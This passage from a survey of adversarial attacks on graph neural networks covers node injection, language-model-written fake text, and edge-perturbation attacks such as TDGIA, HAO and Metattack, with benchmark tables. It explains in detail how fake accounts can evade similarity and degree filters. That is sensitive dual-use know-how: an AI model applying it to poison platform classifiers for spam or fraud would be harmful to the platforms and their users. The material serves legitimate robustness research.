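The third method, WTGIA, nearly matched the attack with the raw word lists. However, the language model used a smaller share of the required words as the list grew, so the attack on Cora and CiteSeer weakened once the list exceeded about 10% of the vocabulary. The attack also depended on the defender's choice of features. When the defender converted the same text to features with a pretrained language model, accuracy on Cora was about 78%, a drop of 9 points instead of 38.

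A defender can also use a language model instead of a graph network. Lei and colleagues gave one the text of each Cora paper and some of its neighbours, without labelled examples. Its accuracy was 78.6% on the clean graph and 74.8% under attack. On PubMed, the model reached 89.8% with or without the neighbours' text, so a defender there could ignore neighbours, including injected papers, without losing accuracy. On Cora, ignoring neighbours lowered accuracy on the clean graph to 67.9%, below the model's accuracy under attack with the neighbours' text.

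*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies text injection to single victims. Its method, ATAG-LLM, uses a language model to write new product descriptions that stay within the site's subject but differ from the victim's text. Some prompts include existing products as examples to imitate or avoid. The attacker measures how similar each draft is to the victim and its most influential neighbours, and uses the least similar one. Each fake product gets one link.

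The experiments used two sets of Amazon products, with links between items that customers often buy or view together. The model had classified every victim product correctly before the attack, so the success rates below count only predictions that changed from correct to incorrect. The columns give the success rates against a GCN when the attack used 5 or 20 fake products per victim.

| Success rate, % | History books, 5 | History books, 20 | Fitness items, 5 | Fitness items, 20 |
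|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA, optimised vectors | 40.4 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| G²A2C, optimised vectors | 23.7 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 69.9 |
| WTGIA, text from word lists | 16.6 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Random on-topic text | 25.6 | 36.7 | 32.9 | 42.3 |
| ATAG-LLM | 25.1 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 91.1 |

On the history books, requiring real text made the attack 15 points less effective than TDGIA with five fake products and 6 points less effective with 20. ATAG-LLM's selection of text worked no better there than asking a language model for any on-topic text. On the fitness items, ATAG-LLM beat every vector method by a wide margin. This was not a clean test of text against vectors, because the attacker knew only a small part of the test labels and none of the training labels, which left the vector methods few labels to learn from. The effectiveness lost by writing real text therefore varies a lot between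 datasets. G-NIA injects only one node, whereas even the weakest version of ATAG-LLM used five accounts against each victim.

Later work tries to make the text fit the links. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that combine a graph with a language model. It argues that earlier attacks plan the text and links separately, so a fake paper often has no plausible reason to be linked to its neighbours, and a language model can then disregard it. The system first drafts a short plan for which part of the victim's topic to keep and which foreign topic to bring in, then uses that plan to guide both the text and the choice of links. It tries several versions on a surrogate model, turns the results into written feedback and revises the plan. It never queries the model under attack.

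S-GAP's success rate was on average 7.02% higher than that of the strongest competing method across four datasets, three models and two kinds of attack (injecting new nodes and editing the victim). A language model rated S-GAP's links as nearly as plausible as those in the original graph. This is only indirect evidence of how human moderators would judge the links, since they may notice different things.

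*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) also chooses text and links together, but it injects the nodes before training to lower accuracy on the whole graph.

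## Injecting new nodes to damage the whole graph without being filtered out

A few fake accounts linked to one user are often enough to change the prediction for that user. To lower accuracy across a whole platform, the same accounts must change the predictions for thousands of users. The attacker must decide which real users to link them to, and how many users each fake account can target before its influence on each becomes too weak. If the platform recognises the fake accounts as a group, it can ignore all of them.

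### How thinly one fake node can be spread

In the earlier GCN example, a fake account with a single link had a weight of 0.32 in the sum for a victim with three friends. That weight would fall to 0.10 with 20 links and 0.04 with 100. The account's total weight over all victims still grows, but only with about the square root of the number of links. With 100 links, it has 14 times the total influence it has with one link, but a seventh of the influence on each victim.

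This dilution depends on the model. Some versions of GraphSAGE give all of a victim's neighbours the same weight, however many links those neighbours have, so a fake account's influence on each victim doesn't shrink as it links to more of them.

A fake node's single set of features also has to work on all of its victims. Words that push a genuine account towards "spam" will help keep a spam account correctly classified. *GAIM* has the same problem when it rewrites existing nodes, and handles it by pushing all of an attacker node's victims towards a single class. As with hijacked accounts, a second fake node adds less damage if it shares its victims with the first.

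### NIPA: fake accounts with fake labels

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, built one of the first whole-graph injection attacks, NIPA. It poisons the training data, so the fake nodes carry labels as well as links. NIPA adds links one at a time:

1. Choose one of the fake nodes.
2. Choose any other node, real or fake, and link the two.
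3. Choose a new label for the fake node.
4. Train a stand-in classifier on the changed graph. The reward is 1 if its accuracy on held-out nodes fell and −1 otherwise.

The attack stops when it has used up its edge budget. It chooses by Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict each option's total future reward and the attacker takes the option with the highest prediction. Sun and colleagues use a separate network for each of the first three steps because a joint decision would have too many options. With 28 fake nodes on Cora-ML, there are about 556,000 combinations of fake node, endpoint and label, but only 2,873 options if the attacker decides them in turn.

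The edge budget gives the fake nodes the same average number of links as the real ones. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent after training on a graph to which the attacker has added 1% or 10% as many fake nodes as there are real ones.

| | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Random links, 1% | 75.8 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| NIPA, 1% | 70.1 | 79.0 | 82.4 |
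| Random links, 10% | 71.5 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| NIPA with random labels, 10% | 63.0 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| NIPA, 10% | 62.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

On Cora-ML, 1% is 28 fake nodes with about 160 links between them. The 6-point drop is roughly 140 extra errors among the 2,248 test nodes, or five per fake node. Most of the damage comes from choosing the links well, since choosing the labels adds only one to two points.

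To check whether the attack was noticeable, Sun and colleagues compared statistics of the graph before and after it. With 1% fake nodes on Cora-ML, the power-law exponent of the degree distribution fell from 1.885 to 1.868, and the number of triangles rose from 1,558 to 1,566. Such statistics hardly change under small attacks of any kind, as Jo and colleagues found for edge changes. The row for PubMed with 5% fake nodes also looks like a mistake, because four of the five statistics match the clean graph almost to the last digit, although they had changed visibly at 2%.

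The statistics don't cover node features, which make NIPA's injected nodes easiest to spot. Each node gets the average feature vector plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. When features record only whether a word is present, nearly all of them are 0, so noise of that size gives a fake paper a large positive or negative value for most of the vocabulary.

### AFGSM: the best words in one step

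NIPA's reinforcement learning is slow because it needs a newly trained classifier to evaluate each link. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, replaced the search with a formula. Their method, AFGSM, was designed to attack one node at a time, but later work used it as a baseline for whole-graph attacks.

AFGSM starts from the linear surrogate that Nettack uses and assumes that one new node barely changes the degrees of the existing nodes. The victim's scores are then linear in the new node's features. As in Nettack, adding word i changes the gap between a wrong class c and the correct class y by a positive number times (W_ic − W_iy), so the best choice for each word is

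$$x_i^*=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } W_{ic}>W_{iy}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The links affect only the positive number, so the attacker can work out this list once and reuse it for every fake node. Each fake node gets a random sample from the list, with as many words as an average real node, and every pair of words in the sample occurs together somewhere in the real data. To place the links, AFGSM computes how much each possible link would change the same gap and adds the best ones, up to the number of links fixed for that node.

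The assumption about degrees is reasonable only for well-connected victims. If a victim has one neighbor, a new link raises its d̃ from 2 to 3, which cuts the weight of its own features by a third.

Extending the formula to the whole graph is harder. It needs one correct class and one wrong class, but 100 victims may belong to a dozen classes. The sign of W_ic − W_iy differs between them, so no single list is best for all victims. The attacker may also have a much smaller budget of about one link per victim, whereas Wang and colleagues' tests allowed ten fake nodes and 20 links for each victim.

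### The KDD Cup and TDGIA

The 2020 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, had a track on attacking and defending graph models. The graph had 659,574 papers and about 2.9 million citations. Attackers could add up to 500 fake papers with up to 100 links each, enough for about one link to each of the 50,000 test papers on which the organisers measured the damage. Attackers saw the graph and the training labels, but not the models, whose weights were fixed before the attack.

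The score was a weighted average over 12 defended models, with the most robust model counting for 24% and the least robust for 1%. An attack that worked only on weak models therefore scored badly. Most of the top entries cut the accuracy of an ordinary GCN from 68.37% to under 35%, but they lowered the defended models' weighted average from 68.57% by less than 4 points.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, more than doubled the damage of the best entry, mainly by choosing better victims. Most contestants had spread their links evenly over the test papers. TDGIA ranks the papers by how much room their existing links leave for a new one:

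$$\lambda_v=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v\,d}}+\frac{0.1}{d_v}$$

Here d_v is the number of links the victim has, and d is the number allowed for each fake node. The first term is based on the weight a GCN would give the fake node, and the second on the weight it would get in a model that averages all neighbours equally. With d = 100, a paper with one link scores 0.19, a paper with four links 0.07, and a paper with 25 links 0.02.

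TDGIA multiplies this score by 0.67 + 0.33p_v, where p_v is the surrogate's probability for the label it first gave the victim. This lowers the scores of victims that are already close to being misclassified by up to a third. The attacker adds the fake nodes in five batches and recomputes the scores before each one, so later batches target new victims.

Once a batch has its links, TDGIA optimises its features. The usual method would minimise ln p_v for every victim, but the gradient of ln p_v is 1/p_v, which grows without limit as p_v approaches zero. The optimiser would then spend most of its effort on victims that it had already beaten. This is the same gap between loss and errors that Ma and colleagues found when they altered existing nodes. TDGIA instead minimises

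$$\max(4+\ln p_v,\;0)^2$$

which is zero once p_v falls below e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The attack also has to keep features within a permitted range. If it simply cut off values at the limit, the gradient there would vanish and the feature would get stuck, so TDGIA passes each value through a sine curve that stays inside the range.

The table shows weighted average accuracy in per cent. The attacks on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit targeted seven models, also with 500 fake nodes of up to 100 links each. FGSM is a standard gradient method that here links the fake nodes at random. SPEIT is the method of the team that won the contest.

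| | KDD Cup graph | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.57 | 71.34 | 95.62 |
| SPEIT | 66.13 | 68.63 | 93.99 |
| FGSM | 65.04 | 68.62 | 93.80 |
| AFGSM, adapted | 64.74 | 66.96 | 93.61 |
| Best contest entry | 64.87 | not tested | not tested |
| TDGIA | 60.49 | 58.53 | 88.14 |

On ogbn-arxiv, the unweighted average accuracy of the seven models fell from 70.86% to 57.00%. This is about 6,700 extra errors among 48,603 victim nodes, or 13 per fake node and one per seven links. NIPA caused nearly one error per link on Cora-ML, but it attacked an ordinary GCN trained on the poisoned graph.

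TDGIA's choice of which nodes to attack mattered more than its smoother loss. Ranking the nodes almost doubled the drop in weighted accuracy on the KDD Cup graph, compared with spreading the links evenly or at random. The smoother loss raised FGSM's drop from 3.53 to 4.14 points and AFGSM's from 3.83 to 4.09. The choice of surrogate also made a difference. Attacks prepared on a GCN with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector to a standard size, lowered weighted accuracy by 8.08 points, compared with 4.87 for attacks prepared on GraphSAGE.

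Zou and colleagues had an advantage over the contestants because they knew that most of the submitted defences removed nodes with close to 100 links. They therefore gave their fake papers at most 88 links. They applied the same cap to FGSM, AFGSM and SPEIT, but could not apply it to the contest entries.

### The same attack on easier and harder victims

Another flaw in the contest was that defenders could see the test papers, without their labels, during training. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, point out that a defender could memorise the genuine papers and treat every unknown one as fake. Their benchmark hides the test nodes until the attack, as if they were new users. Like the contest, it limits the number of fake nodes and the number of links per node. The sample code for Cora sets both limits to 20.

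The benchmark also sorts victims by degree. It leaves out the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, divides the rest into three equal groups, and draws test nodes from each. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of the ten most robust models on grb-aminer, which has the same number of papers and links as the KDD Cup graph. PGD optimises the fake nodes' features over many steps but links them at random.

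| | Fewest links | Middle group | Most links | All test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.1 | 67.2 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| Random fake nodes | 57.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 65.8 |
| PGD | 57.7 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 65.9 |
| TDGIA | 52.4 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 60.8 |

TDGIA lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for the least-connected victims and by half a point for the best-connected ones. PGD did no more damage than random nodes, so optimising the features without choosing the victims did not help against these models. The most robust model, a graph attention network trained on attacked graphs, lost only 0.2 points under TDGIA.

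### Why injection can do more harm than editing

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proved that, against a linear model like Nettack's surrogate, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best editing attack with an equal or larger budget, even though an attacker who can only add nodes seems more restricted than one who can rewire the real ones.

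The main step of the proof converts an editing attack into an injection attack with the same effect. Suppose the editing attack adds a link between the victim u and a real node v. The injection attacker instead adds a new node w, links it to both u and v, and chooses features for w that affect u in exactly the same way. The injection attacker can then improve w's features further, whereas the editing attacker has to use v's features as they are.

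The comparison counts one injected node as one edited edge. Each injected node brings two links and a complete set of features, so a budget that counted links or changed features would be more favourable to editing. Counting them equally is fairer when the attacker is a spammer than when the attacker can edit the database, because a spammer can open an account more easily than get two strangers to befriend each other.

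### Why a simple filter undoes it

The freedom to choose features also gives the attack away. Chen and colleagues show that as the attacker improves w, its features become less and less similar to the victim's. They measure the effect on the victim's neighbourhood with

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\,X_j$$

r_u is the vector a GCN would collect from u's neighbours, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The usual definition of homophily compares labels, but an attacker doesn't know all the labels, so Chen and colleagues compare features.

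For example, suppose the victim has features (1, 0) and three neighbours of equal degree, two with features (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The sum of the neighbours' features points along (2, 1), and the victim's homophily is 0.89. Adding a fake neighbour of the same degree with features (−1, 1) changes the direction of the sum to (1, 2) and lowers the homophily to 0.45.

A defender can ignore links between nodes whose features are too different, which is roughly how GNNGuard, an existing defence, works. The similarity between the victim and the fake neighbour is −0.71, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used, would remove the link. It would also remove the link to the real neighbour with features (0, 1), whose similarity to the victim is 0. The filter loses some genuine information, though not much on a graph where linked nodes are mostly alike.

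Chen and colleagues also prove that such a filter makes the translated injection attack no more harmful than the editing attack it came from. The proof assumes that every node's features identify its label exactly. The model would not need the links in such a graph, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but can't show how well a filter works on real data.

The experiments are better evidence. On Cora, Chen and colleagues injected 60 nodes with up to 20 links each, equal to 2.24% of the nodes but 23.31% of the edges. Each fake paper could have about five times as many links as the average real one. The TDGIA attack reduced the accuracy of a GCN with an edge filter from 83.6% to 83.4%, and that of a GCN with layer normalisation and no filter from 84.5% to 70.7%.

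The filter uses only the graph's current links, and it detects injected nodes more easily than rewired ones. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, like much of this literature, calls injection stealthier than editing because it leaves the original graph unchanged. That may be true for an administrator who checks existing records for changes.

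### HAO: keeping the fake nodes similar

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a reason to stay similar. Their harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) adds a term to whatever loss an injection attack already minimises:

$$\mathcal L^{h}=\mathcal L_{atk}-\frac{\lambda}{|V_{atk}|}\sum_{u\in V_{atk}}h_u$$

V_atk is the set of fake nodes, and λ sets the weight the attacker gives to homophily. Each fake node now has to resemble the nodes it links to while still pushing them towards a wrong class. The filter's low threshold reduces the conflict between these aims. In the example above, a fake neighbour with features (0.2, 1) has a similarity of 0.20 to the victim and passes, although its features point almost entirely towards the other class.

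The table gives accuracy in per cent on Cora. The last column is the average over all 38 models, defended and undefended, that Chen and colleagues tested. AGIA, their own method, alternates between optimising the fake nodes' links and their features.

| | GCN with edge filter | GCN with layer normalisation | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6 | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| PGD, random links | 83.1 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
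| PGD with HAO | 44.0 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 50.8 | 72.9 | 65.2 |
| AGIA | 83.4 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| AGIA with HAO | 39.9 | 55.6 | 53.8 |

With HAO, the filtered GCN does much worse than the 61.75% accuracy of a plain neural network that ignores the links and classifies each paper by its own words. On CiteSeer, TDGIA with HAO cut the filtered GCN's accuracy from 74.8% to 26.5%, while the plain network reached 65.55%. The filter had looked almost perfect only because none of the earlier attacks was designed to evade it.

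HAO usually makes attacks slightly weaker against models without a filter. On Cora, the unfiltered GCN was two points more accurate under TDGIA with HAO than under TDGIA without it, and a larger λ makes this trade-off steeper. Chen and colleagues also tested combined defences, such as an edge filter with layer normalisation and training on attacked examples, and these partly withstood HAO. Against the strongest attack on Cora, AGIA with HAO, the best combination still reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the best model without an attack.

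These results don't confirm TDGIA's lead over random links. Averaged over all models, TDGIA without HAO did more damage than PGD on CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv but less on Cora and on Computers, a graph of products bought together. TDGIA's ranking of victims, which worked well on the KDD Cup graph, is evidently not the best choice on every graph.

Chen and colleagues also tried HAO on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of web pages where linked nodes usually have different labels, and it still helped against filters. On Chameleon, PGD left the best filtered model with 61.9% accuracy without HAO and 52.8% with it. But averaged over all models, PGD did more damage without HAO, leaving accuracy at 33.2%, compared with 38.0% with it. HAO can't be used directly on graphs whose nodes have no features, because it needs features to compare.

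### Several hundred victims at once

An attack can also target a chosen group of nodes, rather than one node or the whole graph, such as the members of a fraud ring who all want to look genuine. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on 800 chosen nodes together, which they call "targeted" despite the large number of victims. Following Zügner and colleagues, they chose 200 nodes with the largest margins, 200 with the smallest, and 400 at random.

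On ogbn-arxiv the attacker could inject 120 nodes, or 0.07% of the graph, with up to 100 links each. This allows up to 12,000 links for 800 victims, or 15 per victim. The average paper in this graph has about 14 links, so half the neighbours of a typical victim could be fake. When an attack has a fixed group of victims, the number of fake links per victim is a better measure of its strength than the share of fake nodes in the graph. PGD with random links lowered the accuracy of a filtered GCN on the victims from 69.4% to 69.2%. With HAO, PGD lowered it to 13.9%.

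The targeted group can also be a class. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) proposes an attack that injects fake nodes before training to damage predictions for one class. It optimises the fake nodes' features, which can be word lists or continuous numbers. A spam ring could use such an attack without knowing in advance which of its accounts the platform would check.

### Other ways to look normal

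Under HAO, fake nodes count as stealthy if they pass a filter based on feature similarity. Other attacks are designed to match different properties of the graph.

*GANI* samples the fake nodes' degrees to keep the graph's structure similar. Most real papers in Cora have far fewer links than the 20 that Chen and colleagues allowed each fake paper, so a fake node with a typical degree reaches fewer victims but loses less weight on each. GANI builds the features from statistics of the real nodes in each class, which gives a fake paper words typical of some real topic. It then searches for neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate sets of links, recombines the best and discards the rest. It ranks candidates by both the damage they do and the drop in homophily they cause. The evidence for stealth is a comparison of the graph's structure and features, and the results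 of outlier detectors run on the injected nodes. This is a broader check than NIPA's because it includes features.

All these checks can miss a pattern that only appears across many fake nodes. *JANUS* (2025) argues that earlier attacks may inject nodes that each look normal locally but together form a visible anomaly in the whole graph. In the KDD Cup, for example, one paper with close to 100 links was unremarkable in a graph of 659,574, but 500 new papers that all had close to 100 links stood out, and the defenders filtered them by their number of links. JANUS treats the attack as learning the distribution of the original data. A reinforcement-learning agent adds the nodes step by step under two constraints, one on how authentic each node looks locally and one on how well all the injections together fit the structure of the whole graph.

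*PEANUT* (2026) presents PEA, an attack designed for simplicity rather than disguise. PEA adds nodes after training, uses no gradients and needs only one query to the model. It exploits the way many graph networks multiply the features by the adjacency matrix, or a close variant, at every layer. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are patterns over the nodes that the multiplication stretches or shrinks without changing their shape. A disturbance that lines up with a strongly stretched pattern passes through the layers with little loss, while other disturbances tend to fade. PEA builds its injected nodes so that the disturbance lines up with one of these eigenvectors.

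Mafi and colleagues' closed-form attack uses the same effect. It changes each node in proportion to the square root of its degree, a pattern that follows the leading eigenvector of a GCN's normalised adjacency matrix. Unlike PEA, it needs the model's weights to choose the features. PEA's abstract reports consistent losses of performance on three kinds of graph task. PEA's realism depends on leaving the original nodes and links unchanged, but the edge filters show that this alone doesn't make injected nodes hard to find.

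## Changing edges anywhere in the graph, and what each flipped prediction costs

An injection attacker adds accounts but leaves the links between existing users alone. Someone who can tamper with the stored graph, such as an intruder in the platform's database, can add or delete a link between any two users. Researchers usually limit these attacks to changing between 1% and 10% of the graph's edges, with no limit on how many nodes those edges touch.

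On Cora-ML, 5% of the edges is 399, and the attacker can pick which edges to change from about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. Nobody can try every combination, so the main methods use gradients to estimate which changes would do the most damage. The harder problem is dividing a small budget among thousands of nodes that could be misclassified.

### Metattack: gradients through training

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presents an attack, commonly known as Metattack, on models that train on the changed graph.

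Suppose the model starts from weights θ₀ and trains for T steps of size α:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal L_{train}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big)$$

Every step uses the adjacency matrix A, so the final weights depend on A too. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to A then has two parts:

$$\nabla_A\mathcal L_{atk}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{atk}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}\right]$$

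The first term in the brackets is an edge's effect on the predictions if the weights stay fixed. The second is its effect through the weights, and the attacker computes it by differentiating back through all the training steps (100 in the main experiments). The whole expression is a meta-gradient, which researchers normally use to improve the settings of a training run.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes. The stronger version of the attack, Meta-Self, replaces them with predictions:

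1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and predict a label for every unlabelled node. The surrogate is the linear two-layer GCN from Nettack.
2. Train the surrogate again, from new random weights, on the current graph. Compute the meta-gradient of its loss on the predicted labels.
3. Score every pair of nodes. The score of a missing edge is its gradient. The score of an existing edge is its gradient with the sign reversed, because deleting an edge lowers its entry in A from 1 to 0.
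4. Flip the pair with the highest score, skipping any change that would leave a node without links or fail Nettack's test of the degree distribution.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the changed graph. DICE is a baseline that uses all the true labels to delete links within classes and add links between classes at random.

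| | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE, 5% of edges | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Meta-Self, 1% | 17.0 | 29.2 | 11.4 |
| Meta-Self, 5% | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-Self, 10% | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

On Cora-ML, changing 80 edges (1%) caused about ten extra errors, which is within the noise. Changing 399 edges caused about 200 extra errors, or one for every two edges changed. On CiteSeer, changing 5% of the edges was enough to make the GCN worse than a simple classifier that ignores the edges.

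About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. DICE follows the same pattern but did far less damage, so the pattern alone doesn't explain Metattack's effect. Most of the damage comes from the weights the GCN learns on the changed graph. With 25% of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the clean graph classified 83% of the nodes correctly on the changed graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. A GCN trained on the changed graph reached only 52%, even on the clean graph. A version of the attack that ignored the effect on the weights raised the error rate on Cora-ML to just 17.2% with a 5% budget.

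A platform that trains on a trusted snapshot and keeps its weights would therefore lose little to this attack. The attacker also needs to see much of the graph. When Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker see only 30% of the nodes, a 10% budget raised the error rate on Cora-ML to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for an attacker who saw the whole graph. Metattack also computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, which limits it to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

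### Projected gradient descent on edges

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack on a model whose weights are fixed. The attack chooses edges with projected gradient descent (PGD), which some injection attacks use for features. Each pair of nodes gets a number s between 0 and 1, where 1 means the attacker flips the edge. These numbers can add up to at most the edge budget Δ.

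In each round, the attacker takes a gradient step, which turns the numbers into new values a that may break these limits. The projection then restores them:

$$s_i=\min\big(\max(a_i-\mu,\,0),\,1\big)$$

Here μ is zero if the values fit the budget after the attacker clips them to the range from 0 to 1. Otherwise, μ is the amount to subtract from every value before clipping so that the results add up to exactly Δ. For example, with a budget of one edge and three candidates at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, μ is 0.3 and the new values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the two strongest candidates share the budget.

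After 200 rounds, the attacker treats the numbers as probabilities and draws 20 random sets of edges. In the example, a draw contains the first edge with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The attacker discards draws that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

Xu and colleagues also built the min-max attack for models that are retrained. It alternates between training the weights to resist the current edge changes and improving the changes against the new weights. The table shows the misclassification rate in per cent with 5% of the edges changed.

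| | Cora, fixed model | Cora, retrained | CiteSeer, fixed model | CiteSeer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2 | not reported | 28.9 | not reported |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 39.7 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | not tested | 36.0 | not tested |
| Min-max, cross-entropy loss | 26.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 37.5 |

PGD did clearly more damage than Metattack to a fixed model. Neither method was consistently better against retrained models, and Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights may have been poor for reasons unrelated to the attack.

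When the model is fixed, each additional edge change adds less error. On Cora, PGD added 9.8 points to the error rate by changing 5% of the edges, but changing another 5% added only 4.8 points. On Cora-ML, Metattack gained more from the second 5% (10.0 points) than from the first (7.9), probably because bad weights affect every node at once.

### Random blocks of edges for large graphs

PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The full adjacency matrix takes about 115 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv and about 24 terabytes for ogbn-products. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), which Alom and colleagues later tested on single victims.

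PR-BCD works on a random block of node pairs instead of all of them. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs whose numbers are above zero and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, it also replaces the lowest of these, so that at least half of the block is new. After a set number of rounds, PR-BCD stops changing the block, fine-tunes the remaining numbers, and draws the final edges as PGD does. The extra memory depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible edges.

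PR-BCD never evaluates most node pairs, but this weakens it little. With 10% of Cora-ML's edges changed, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. GR-BCD, a greedy version that flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block, lowered it to 62.2%. Small blocks weakened the attack more on larger graphs, though running it longer partly made up for this.

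On ogbn-arxiv, training a GCN and attacking it took less than two minutes. On ogbn-products, changing roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores the edges. That is about 1.2 million edges, so the result is more relevant to an insider with access to the whole database than to someone with a few accounts.

### How the loss function divides the budget

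With one victim, almost any loss that rises as the prediction gets worse will do. With thousands of victims, the loss also decides which of them receive edges, because the attacker flips the edges that raise the total fastest. Geisler and colleagues compared three common kinds. For a node with raw scores z, correct class y and probability p_y for that class, they are

$$\text{CE}=-\ln p_y,\qquad \text{CW}=\min\big(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y,\;0\big),\qquad \text{tanh margin}=\tanh\big(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y\big)$$

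CE is cross-entropy. CW comes from Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image classifiers and stops rising once the node is misclassified. The tanh margin, which Geisler and colleagues proposed, levels off at both ends.

For example, suppose three nodes in a two-class graph have margins of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The model already misclassifies the first, barely gets the second right, and is confident about the third. Their probabilities for the correct class are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.95, and the correct class's raw score minus the other class's is −1.10, 0.20 and 2.94. The table shows how fast each loss rises as the attacker starts to lower the correct class's raw score.

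| | Margin −0.5 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh margin | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

An attacker who follows cross-entropy gains most by lowering the first node's margin further, which causes no new error. An attacker who follows the Carlini-Wagner loss leaves that node alone but has no reason to prefer the second node to the third, even though flipping the third takes about 15 times as large a change in its raw scores. In the worst case, this attacker spends the whole budget on confident nodes and flips none of them. An attacker who follows the tanh margin puts most of the effort into the second node, where a new error takes the smallest change.

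(Xu and colleagues wrote their version of the Carlini-Wagner loss with probabilities instead of raw scores. In that form the values for the second and third nodes are 0.50 and 0.10, so the objection is weaker.)

The tanh margin deliberately gives some weight to nodes that are already misclassified. Under the Carlini-Wagner loss, a victim's gradient drops to zero once an edge flips its prediction, so the edge's number s stops growing. The projection still subtracts μ from every number in each round. After a few rounds the edge is so weak that the model classifies the victim correctly again, and the attack starts over. The remaining gradient of the tanh margin pushes victims a safe distance past the boundary. A cross-entropy loss that counts only correctly classified nodes has the same problem as Carlini-Wagner, which may be why it greatly helped greedy attacks but barely helped PGD.

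In some runs with small budgets, Geisler and colleagues saw the cross-entropy loss rise throughout the attack, while accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost completely. The loss in Ma and colleagues' feature attack also rose faster than the number of errors, but that attack had already flipped most of the nodes within reach. A cross-entropy edge attack wastes much of its budget on nodes that were misclassified before the attack.

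The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent on Cora-ML after PGD attacks that differ only in the loss. Without an attack, the accuracy was 82.7%.

| Edges changed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.5 | 76.7 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.8 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Tanh margin | 79.7 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 53.7 |

With a budget of 5% of the edges, attacking with the tanh margin loss lowered the GCN's accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 6.0 for cross-entropy and 4.3 for Carlini-Wagner. A result against a "PGD attack" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the loss.

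The tanh margin's advantage did not always carry over to other models. Geisler and colleagues tested the same changed edges on a GCN variant that replaces the usual sum with a robust average. At the 25% budget, accuracy was 68.4% with the edges chosen using cross-entropy and 71.6% with those chosen using the tanh margin.

They also prove that attacking correctly classified nodes in order of increasing margin causes the most errors possible if the victims' receptive fields don't overlap and the number of edges needed to flip a node depends only on its margin. Real graphs violate both conditions. For example, a well-connected node with a small margin can be harder to flip than a poorly connected node with a larger one, because each new edge has less weight.

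### Gradient debiasing

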